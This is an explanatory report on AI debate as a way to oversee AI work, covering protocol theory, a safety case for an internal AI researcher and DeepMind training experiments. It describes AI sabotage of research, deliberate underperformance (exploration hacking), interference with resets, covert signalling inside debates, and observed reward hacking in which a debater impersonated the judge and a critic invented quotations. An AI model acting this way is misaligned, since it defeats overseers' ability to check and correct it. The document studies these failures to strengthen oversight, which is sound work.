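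Companies other than OpenAI are also making progress. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Ken Ono, founding mathematician of the startup Axiom, said its system had in some cases taken an open problem and produced a complete machine-checked proof in about 24 hours. Anyone who developed debate mainly to check mathematics would have reason to worry that the proof checker Lean would overtake it.

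But models are also producing more work to check. OpenAI formalised all ten of its August results. Better tools had made far more mathematics checkable by October, when it formalised about 156 results, but about 216 others had no formal proofs.

Formalisation can also leave the original argument unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem without exposing the error in the original proof.

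Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate is stated in the written proof as requiring control of four additional derivatives, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that it is right. Anders Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

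How much this matters depends on what the AI was asked to do. A faithful formal statement and a Lean proof are enough if the task was to find out whether a theorem is true, but not if it was to write an explanation that other people can use. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't establish how often translation would fail in practice.

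Most work outside mathematics has no formal language, so developers have turned to other kinds of reward. One is a rubric, a list of criteria on which a grader, often another AI model, scores an answer. A rubric for a report on housing policy might include estimating the cost, citing recent studies and discussing the main objections. This is much better than asking whether the report is good. But a report could meet all these criteria and still recommend a policy that would raise rents, because it rests on a misreading of the most important study. A critic in a debate can look for any fault in a particular report, including those the rubric misses because nobody anticipated them.

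Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From RLVR to RLSVR* that rubrics, AI judges and learned reward models all introduce bias and prevent a model from becoming better than its evaluator. They offer this as a reason to try another approach but did not measure it, so it is not strong evidence about how far better rubrics could go.

Their own approach supports the objection more directly. They turn an open-ended task, such as summarising a document, into a game. Several copies of a model write summaries, but one, the "spy", sees a version of the document with important information missing. The players read all the summaries and vote on who the spy is. A program can check the votes because it chose the spy. Players earn rewards for identifying the spy and for writing summaries that don't make them look like the spy. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had win rates of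 75.4% on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing, well ahead of other self-improvement methods.

This is a clever way to get a useful reward without a human grader, but it does not make the summaries checkable. Although the program can confirm whether a vote was correct, the writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive from other models. If all the players share a false belief, a summary that repeats it won't arouse suspicion.

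The objection is strong for pure mathematics and routine programming, where n should be lower than it seemed a year ago. It is weaker for work that depends on choosing the right question, interpreting ambiguous evidence or deciding whether a system is safe. Companies could choose not to give such work to AI, but those racing to improve their own models have a great deal to lose by keeping AI out of research.

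### An AI researcher inside an AI company

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published the most detailed description of a deployment that would need debate. They imagine a company internally using a system somewhat better than people at AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions and suggests ideas but cannot run code. Another carries out research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks, then send back a report resembling a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

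Typical assignments include choosing a method for storing context in an AI agent and improving a technique for removing knowledge from a model. The company excludes questions that call for value judgements. It mainly fears that the system will sabotage the research, perhaps by faking data, running misleading experiments or hiding bugs in code.

This example fits the insurance argument much better than mathematics does. The work is hard to review because checking a report might mean repeating a week of experiments. Errors could also do serious harm, because the company might use the results to train its next system or to decide whether that system is safe. But Buhl and colleagues largely assume that unaided reviewers would miss too many errors. They don't measure how many, and they list the accuracy of human judges as a topic for further research. A company could test this now by planting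 errors in AI-written research papers and counting how many its staff find.

To argue that the system is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

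The company needs all four. A perfect debate protocol would help little if the models had not learned to play it well, and a low error rate would offer little assurance if one error could cause a disaster.

### Has the system learned to play well?

Playing well means reaching an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing strategy. The company can see when training has stopped improving the models, but the models may have settled on a mediocre strategy that small changes can't improve, even though a very different one would win more often.

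Buhl and colleagues are most worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. Suppose Bob can expose Alice's false claims but never does. Training then never rewards him for exposing them, so it cannot teach him to do it more often. To an observer, the two models might appear to have finished learning.

One possible test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob to beat her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she was already playing well. The test is less convincing if Bob is still holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest several other approaches, including studying the models' internal workings, but say they don't currently know how to get robust guarantees. They call this a major gap in their argument.

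### Does playing well mean giving correct answers?

The company needs debate because it cannot check the system's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, in which a simulated human judge would assess the whole tree of arguments rather than the single line that a debate follows. M would take far too much computation to run. The company would need to show that M's answers are mostly true and that debate gives nearly the same answers with a feasible amount of computation.

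Debate might fail to match M because of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. M would find the flaw by checking everything. A real opponent might know that something was wrong but be unable to say what, so the false argument would go unrefuted. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a newer protocol would solve this problem, but only for questions where small errors along the way don't change the final answer. For other questions, their protocol returns no answer. That would be safe, but the protocol wouldn't be very useful if most research questions were of this second kind.

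M could also be wrong. Some true claims may be impossible to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an experiment will fail. It may also be easy to defend some false claims if a word changes its meaning during the argument. For example, "safe" might mean in one part that a model passed its tests, and in another that it will never cause harm. Judges who see only one part at a time could approve both without noticing the change.

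The judgements that go into the debate also have to be good enough. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds of training, but systematic ones lead to reward hacking. The company would probably train another model to imitate the human judges, which adds the risk that this model is inaccurate or even deliberately misleading. Trial debates in mathematics could show how often judges are right, but judges might do worse on questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

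### Will it keep giving correct answers?

A model that behaved well in training may behave differently in deployment, because the work is unfamiliar or because it was only pretending to be well-behaved. Buhl and colleagues therefore want debate to continue after deployment. Debaters would argue over every answer and action, and the company would regularly retrain the model on the results.

Retraining can correct a system's bad behavior, but it cannot undo harm already done. The method is therefore suitable only for what Christiano calls low-stakes settings, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, then ρ · k has to be small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a bad decision costs a large company at most $1,000 and the company retrains the system every 100 decisions.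 A system that suddenly went wrong could cost $100,000 before retraining had any effect. The company could accept that loss, but it could not accept the same arrangement if a single decision might release a dangerous system.

Buhl and colleagues give a rough limit on the total loss over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system. Apart from a constant factor, it is

ρ · k · √T + ρ · ε · T

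where ε is the share of cases in which a well-trained system still makes mistakes. The first part is the cost of learning. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision falls over time. The second part comes from errors that debate fails to correct, and its average never falls. However long the company keeps retraining, the system cannot become more reliable than the debates that train it.

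### Can the remaining errors do serious harm?

Buhl and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that the system will use every remaining error to do as much damage as possible. The company then has to estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. A run would then average ten bad actions. Sabotage that requires 50 would be practically impossible, but about 97% of runs would include at least five.

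However, bad actions may not be independent. Over 100 runs, the same 1% average allows for 1,000 bad actions, and a deceptive system might commit them all in one run. The company resets the datacentre between runs partly to make it harder for the system to coordinate across them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the system might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might act alike without communicating.

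The company also checks the finished report. It trains a version of the model to look for untrue claims, holds several debates about the report and uses it only if it passes every time. If a false report had a 30% chance of passing each of five independent debates, its chance of passing all five would be 0.24%. But if a true report had a 90% chance of passing each debate, the company would reject 41% of its true reports. And if all the judges had the same blind spot, a false report that exploited it could pass five debates as easily as one. The check might also miss a report that misleads without making any untrue claims.

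This reasoning fails if a few errors could cause a catastrophe, as they might with the most powerful systems. Buhl and colleagues still think the low-stakes case is worth solving, because a carefully contained AI that does research could help make later systems safe. They also suggest holding debates about possible actions before the system takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

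### Three grades of readiness

Debate could be useful to a company long before it met all these requirements. The least demanding use is spot checking, where people use debate to decide which results to examine more closely. Debate would only need to help them find more errors for the same effort.

Suppose 20 of the 216 or so mathematical results without Lean proofs contain serious errors. If debate flagged half of the flawed results and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, experts would have about 30 results to examine, ten of them flawed. Examining 30 chosen at random would turn up only about three. Debate would still miss ten flawed results, so experts could not treat the unflagged results as verified.

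Using debate as a training reward is more demanding because it invites reward hacking. A judge who wrongly accepts one argument in a hundred might be adequate for spot checks, but a model in training could learn to make such arguments constantly. The judge therefore has to stay accurate against debaters that have spent thousands of rounds learning to win. It also has to be cheap enough to use that often. A developer at this stage would not need a proven limit on errors, but would need evidence that debate produces a better model than the alternatives.

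Debate would have to meet the strictest requirements if it were used in a safety case. A company would need a credible upper bound on the error rate, reasons to believe that the models were not deliberately underperforming, and a deployment in which the remaining errors could not do serious harm. Evidence that debate usually helps would not be enough, because the failures might be concentrated in the cases that matter. The company might be able to combine debate with other evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several imperfect but independent arguments could together make a decent case.

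The value of starting early differs between these uses. Suppose, for illustration, that the warning time is one year and that debate takes one year to become useful for spot checks, two years to become a reliable training reward and four years to support a safety case. A company that waited for the warning would have spot checks in time, but it would get the training reward a year late and the safety case three years late. It could wait if it expected to need only spot checks. It would need to start earlier if it planned to train systems on hard-to-check work, or to trust them with research that could affect the safety of their successors.

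## The rules of debate: what the theory has produced and how long it took

A developer cannot train debaters until it has chosen the rules they will follow. Researchers proposed the original rules in May 2018 and were still improving them in October 2026. Most progress came from finding a fault in one set of rules and designing another that avoided it, usually with some trade-off.

This work is mathematical. Researchers model the debaters and the judge as computer programs, and human judgement as a black box that returns a verdict on a short question without revealing how the person reached it. They try to prove that a protocol is complete, meaning that an honest debater can win when defending a true answer, and sound, meaning that an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a false one. The proofs cover any AI system that meets their assumptions, including systems nobody has built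 yet, so a protocol's value depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

### 2018: debaters who can compute anything

Irving and colleagues showed that longer debates let a judge settle harder questions. A judge alone can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If Alice may propose an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. If Bob may then object, the judge can settle whether some plan survives every possible objection. Each further statement adds a level of difficulty, so debates whose length can grow with the question cover PSPACE.

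The theorem makes the strong assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and he might have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem doesn't establish what happens if he can't.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano extended debate to a class of problems thought to be even larger. In their method, called cross-examination, the judge questions copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Lying becomes harder because the copies have to tell the same story. But their proof also assumed unlimited computing power.

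### 2020: lies that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in the same year. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about prime numbers.

Alice and Bob are debating whether a 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that she is wrong about at least one range, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a range that has no factors, Alice wins. If he picks one that has a factor, she divides it into ten smaller ranges, and he has to guess again. To win, he would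 need to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row.

This challenges the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Alice needs almost no computation to lie, and Bob cannot refute her with any feasible amount. The judge can't reject arguments of this kind, because Alice could make the same argument about a number that really is prime. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, which suggests that debaters may drift towards them in some settings.

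### 2023: writing out the whole argument

In November 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published doubly-efficient debate, which removes the guessing. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a false step by working through the argument himself, which takes about as long as it took Alice to write it.

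The name refers to the modest effort required of both the debaters and the judge. If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs time on the order of T · log T and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. A developer could therefore train a model to write long contracts while showing human raters only a fixed number of sentences from each.

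People often disagree, so the protocol also allows for judgements that vary. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes one study because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study has this flaw. If she says three quarters and Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

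This version requires that small changes in human judgement don't add up to a large change in the answer. If the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on each question, the chance of a final "yes" must shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. The protocol samples the disputed judgement 192 · d² · log 100 times, where d = 150 · K, which is about 20 million samples when K is 1. The proof requires only that the number stay the same as arguments get longer, so the authors had little reason to make it small. They also checked the theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants. The result is a guide to how debate scales, but nobody could follow the protocol literally with human judges.

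*Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, finds that a judge has to inspect only on the order of log n bits of a debate about a question of size n. Doubling the size of the question therefore adds only a fixed amount of reading.

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. For a large change to a computer program, she would have to explain how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The protocol doesn't help when a correct answer has no step-by-step argument of manageable length. The doubly-efficient debate paper also left open whether debate can work with a judge who is consistently wrong about certain questions.

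### 2025: making the liar find the flaw

In the older, recursive form of debate, Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, the debaters choose one to examine, and she breaks that one down in turn, so she doesn't have to write out the whole argument. A dispute over a large program might come down to which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to recover this advantage without making debate vulnerable to obfuscated arguments again.

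Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. If Alice named the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob was.

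In the prime-number example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has about a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she cannot reliably pick a range where he is badly wrong, and her obfuscation no longer helps her.

Bob might also lie by giving low probabilities to true claims. If he keeps lying, the human judgement in the last round exposes him. If he switches to the truth earlier, his new estimates contradict his old ones. Alice gains either way, and the rewards grow each round so that her gain outweighs her earlier losses.

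However, Bob could escape by moving towards the truth in steps too small to notice. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's must be at most ρ · ε. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, and each has a 10% chance of being false. If exactly one is always false, the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10.

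An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and can find a stable way to break down her argument. If she can't find one, she loses even if her answer is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. That rules out many mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

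The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is weaker than in 2023. It holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has chosen. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step requires already knowing the right answers. In practice, training would have to find him. The bound on the computation he needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and has 90 digits for 99 subclaims.

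The original proof was also wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others) instead of the probability of each subclaim alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper, dated July 2026, lists them as authors. Buhl and colleagues' safety case, published a month before the flawed proof, already depended on a protocol of this kind to deal with obfuscated arguments.

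### October 2026: checking the evidence at random

The three of them then designed a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen and published it as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their main example, an AI has done social science research and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

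Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers, or two thirds, support the claim. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it. Alice must then have misreported at least 17 of the 66, or about one sixth of the total. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching a lie is at least 17 in 66, just over 1/4, even though he doesn't know which papers she misreported.

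Now suppose Alice cites only 50 papers. One misreported paper could overturn the majority, and a random pick would find it only one time in 50. Bob may therefore reject the argument as too sensitive, and Alice loses even if she described all 50 papers correctly. This is harsh but reasonable, because reading a paper involves judgement, and a conclusion that one mistaken reading out of 50 could overturn doesn't deserve much trust.

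Bob calculates an argument's sensitivity, which is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate, as follows:

1. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more.
2. Any set of errors that would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1.
3. The smallest total weight that satisfies this rule is ρ.

With 66 papers cited, changing the conclusion takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ, the sum of the weights, is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 cited, one error changes the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights, his chance of finding a false one is at least 1/ρ.

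The judge might still be unable to tell whether Alice has described the chosen paper correctly. In that case, she breaks that claim into subclaims and Bob picks again. After an agreed number of levels, d, the judge decides the claim that remains. A false answer survives each level with some probability, but the chance of catching it in a whole debate is at least

1 / ρ^d

With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim never loses, so a developer can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. About 290 debates would catch a false answer with 99% probability. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³, or nearly a million, judgements. With five levels instead of three, the developer would need about 4,700 debates. The number of debates needed is of order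 ρ^d, which is manageable only if arguments are both robust and fairly shallow.

In training, a developer could hold just one debate about each answer. But a model that lies might then lose only one debate in 64, so training would discourage lying only slowly.

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average. Honest play is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The researchers expect this to make training more stable, though they didn't train any models to test this.

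They also proved that no other protocol can do much better on the same kind of argument. If a checker has to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, it must consult human judgement at least

(1 − 2ε) · ρ^d

times. With ρ equal to 4, three levels and 99% accuracy, the minimum is 63. This total includes Bob's consultations as well as the judge's. In practice, Bob's would be predictions of what a person would say. The reasoning is that a checker making fewer consultations would probably miss some set of judgements that could change the answer.

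The lower bound assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that human judgement is a black box. Some of the most powerful proof methods in computer science examine a computation's code, and nobody has comparable access to how human judgement works. A protocol that used the structure of human judgement in some other way might still beat the bound.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, takes a rival approach, constructing proofs in which a single AI convinces the judge without an opponent. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes it, the method works if the answer would stay the same even with a small fraction of the human judgements wrong, or if those judgements follow a special algebraic pattern. Resistance to errors is a form of low sensitivity, so a developer that removed Bob would still need robust arguments unless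 it could rely on the algebraic pattern. The developer would also have to specify the whole computation in advance, while in debate Alice can break down her claims as she goes.

### Correct verdicts may not be enough

All these protocols aim at correct verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) pointed out that a debater can reach the right verdict and still pursue a hidden aim. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Many pieces of evidence would be enough, and she could favor those hinting that the owner neglected maintenance. The verdict would be correct, but she would also have influenced what people believe about whether the owner was negligent, a question nobody asked her to settle.

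Holland and colleagues worked out how this could happen in doubly-efficient debate. Alice states a probability at every step, and the judge has to overlook small errors, so she can shift all her numbers slightly up to signal one thing or slightly down to signal another. If each shift is Δ, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until nothing remains hidden. With K equal to 1, the proof covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, and a clear signal would take millions of steps. A practical protocol would have to tolerate larger errors, so Alice could send a clear signal in far fewer steps.

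The remedy is to let Bob object if Alice's errors lean in one direction over many rounds. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so a consistent lean suggests that the errors are deliberate. Over 100 rounds, Bob can detect a bias about ten times smaller than in a single round. An unbiased Alice with a true answer still wins at least 60% of the time, but an Alice whose bias is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The check makes more work for the judge, and it blocks only this way of sending signals.

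A more basic problem is that training may never find a good strategy, even if one exists. In November 2026, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* observed that earlier proofs mostly assume the debaters know what the judge will accept. Real debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, and they never see the true answers.

One of the paper's examples has two possible answers and two arguments. One argument settles the question whatever Bob says, but with the other, the verdict depends on his reply. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, and Bob replies badly, she wins. She then has no reason to change, and can keep giving the wrong answer forever. This happens a quarter of the time.

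Bob replies badly because the usual scoring gives him no reason to do better. It counts how many debates he would lose in the worst case, where Alice is always right and he loses every time, whatever he says. If the scoring counts only the debates he could have won, he has a reason to make the useful reply, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Better scoring doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, opposing debaters can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters working together make at most one mistake. Wrong verdicts also lead to more mistakes in debate than in ordinary learning. Suppose a learner would make up to ten mistakes on a problem if the judge were perfect. If the judge instead gave 100 wrong verdicts, an ordinary learner could keep its mistakes to roughly 100 over the long run, but for some problems a learner relying on debate would make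 on the order of 1,000.

These examples were designed to cause problems, and they are much simpler than real debates. Language models also already know a lot about human judgement, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023, so they wouldn't have to learn from scratch what a judge finds convincing. Still, the examples show that good rules don't guarantee good training, so a developer has to train debaters and see what they learn.

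### What lasts, and what had to wait

The theorems won't go out of date as models improve. The 2025 proof compares Bob's computing power only with Alice's, so it applies equally to weak and strong models. A developer that pays for this work early won't have to pay for it again with each new generation. But the theorems are useful only if their assumptions hold, which depends on the models and the work they do. No proof can establish that a model knows the answers to its own subclaims or that real research arguments have low sensitivity.

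The lower bound means that theorists can't find a way to check the same arguments with much less work unless they get around the black-box assumption. That weakens one reason for a company to wait. Waiting could still help if someone discovered how to make important arguments less sensitive.

Some of the eight years was unavoidable because later work depended on earlier results, so even a company in a hurry could not have commissioned all these papers at once. Nobody could design rules to prevent obfuscated arguments until somebody had noticed them. Prover-estimator debate was an attempt to recover what doubly-efficient debate had given up, and the 2026 protocol and its lower bound both depend on the idea of stability introduced in 2025.

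But the work could probably have been done faster than the dates suggest. Only a few people were doing it, and Irving was an author of the 2018, 2023 and 2025 protocols. Much of the mathematics behind the 2026 protocol was older than AI debate. Scott Aaronson had studied essentially the same measure of sensitivity in 2008, and Raghav Kulkarni and Avishay Tal wrote about it in 2016. With more researchers, someone might have made the connection years earlier.

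More researchers might also have found the error in the 2025 proof sooner, but someone would still have had to read the proof closely after it was written. Theory needs no training runs, so doing it early costs little compared with training debaters. A company that put off the theory until a deployment needed debate would have to use some of its warning time to check the proofs, or train its models under rules that might not work.

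## Training models to debate

A developer that has chosen its debate rules still needs a model that can play every role, rewards that set the players against each other, a judge, and a way to stop either player from winning with tricks. The most complete published attempt at this is the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. Its rules are far simpler than the protocols theorists have been refining since 2023. Alice never breaks her claim into subclaims, and the debate ends after one critique or, in a longer version, one rebuttal.

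Hardly anyone has trained models under the more elaborate rules, so most of what researchers know about training debaters concerns the simplest form of debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full trial of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

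### What goes into a run

The model that plays both Alice and Bob is comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reasons privately before writing a response that the other player and the judge can read. Using one model instead of two halves the memory needed, but what it learns as Bob may interfere with what it learns as Alice.

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen during training. On its own, it solves 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The larger model starts slightly below that level but soon exceeds it, so the judge is weaker than the model it supervises for most of the run.

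The training program also has to work out which turn deserves credit for a verdict. It picks one turn at random, plays the debate once up to that point, and samples several versions of that turn. If the turn is Bob's, he writes several critiques of the same solution and the judge votes on each. Suppose one critique leaves Alice with two of the eight votes and another leaves her with six. Her solution was the same both times, so the algorithm makes Bob more likely to write critiques like the first. About half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob.

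As in the original plan for debate, users would see only Alice's answers, so Bob's only role is to make her reward more accurate. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would consider the protocol to be working even if Bob lied, as long as Alice learned to write correct solutions. A company that used debate to check individual answers could not be as tolerant of Bob's lies, because it would be acting on the verdicts themselves.

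### A small gain in accuracy and a steadier judge

Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% under plain RLAIF, with no Bob, and at 74.7% with debate. Another model, trained with rewards from a program with access to the true answers, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, and it comes from three runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is even less certain, since the team did only one run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the figure would have been about 37%.

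More usefully, accuracy under debate stayed near its peak instead of falling as it did under plain RLAIF. Debate's practical advantage could therefore be much larger than two points for a developer that cannot tell when to stop training.

Debate also kept the judge from getting worse. The team measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If the judge accepts *a* correct solutions and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong solutions and *d* correct ones, the coefficient is

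(a·b − c·d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

This is better than counting correct verdicts because a judge can be right most of the time while barely telling good solutions from bad. For example, if 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones is right 84% of the time and scores 0.61. If Alice then learns to make almost anything sound convincing, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, it is still right 72% of the time, but its score drops to 0.20.

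The transcripts show that Alice achieved this without an opponent by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, as if somebody had already approved her solution. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his prompt told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because attacking her solutions earned him more reward.

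Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, the model did so at first, and in one case wrote that it had forgotten it was supposed to be wrong. Training brought it back to roughly the usual peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that follows a prompt to mislead is easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead.

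The experiment may have made debate look weaker than it is, because the judge votes only on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Her answer might be right even if Bob exposes a mistake in her reasoning, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

The team then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could seldom solve a problem unaided. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool it sooner than before. One critique made the judge harder to fool and Alice's solutions more accurate, and adding a rebuttal from Alice improved both further. Training with the handicapped judge and a rebuttal worked almost as well as training with the normal judge and one critique. In early tests with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

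This is encouraging for a developer whose models will eventually become more capable than their judges, because the developer could add rounds to make up some of the difference. But in the extra rounds, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice replied in bold and capital letters and accused him of misconduct. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking debate prevents or why the judge stays accurate, so it is hard to predict whether the effect would hold if the gap between the debaters and the judge were larger.

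### Keeping the critic from winning too easily

Debate failed in DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which Alice wrote solutions and Bob critiqued them. The judge was biased towards long answers, so Bob's critiques kept getting longer until he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob also has the advantage of going second, because he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will withstand any critique he makes.

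The team fixed this by penalising Bob for exceeding a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, although at 150 he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Debate training also needed a learning rate four times lower to remain stable, so each step changed the model less. Alice took longer to peak because only half of each batch trained her solutions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the developer restricts them.

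The word limit made debate work on competition problems, but it could prevent Bob from doing his job on the tasks for which a company would need him. A hundred words is plenty to explain that Alice counted the multiples of 10 twice, but might be far too few to explain why the statistical method in a long research report doesn't support its conclusion. Better judges or rules that punish bluffing directly might allow longer critiques, but nobody at DeepMind has shown this yet.

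Kenton and colleagues report that another team met the same problem at about the same time. That team trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, on an easier set of mathematics problems. The model could already solve most of them, so the team weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Its solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

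Those two results can both hold because a judge that is often wrong can still provide a useful training signal. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but Alice still doubles her chance of winning by being right. Such a judge could be of some use for rewards even though it is useless for deciding whether to accept a particular answer. Training would stop helping only if the critic became so persuasive that correctness no longer affected the verdict.

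The balancing problem exists because debaters have a judge to persuade. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models for cooperative multi-agent debate using known answers as the reward, so bluffing gains them nothing. That approach isn't available for tasks that are hard to check.

The DeepMind team could tell that a run without word limits had failed because it knew the right answers. On an open-ended task, a developer would see only that Bob was winning, which could mean that he was fooling the judge or that Alice's work was poor. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring success on such tasks with a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. This would work for experiments on small models, but a company training its most capable system has no stronger model to use as that judge. It would have to balance the game on problems with checkable answers and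 hope that the same settings worked for open-ended tasks.

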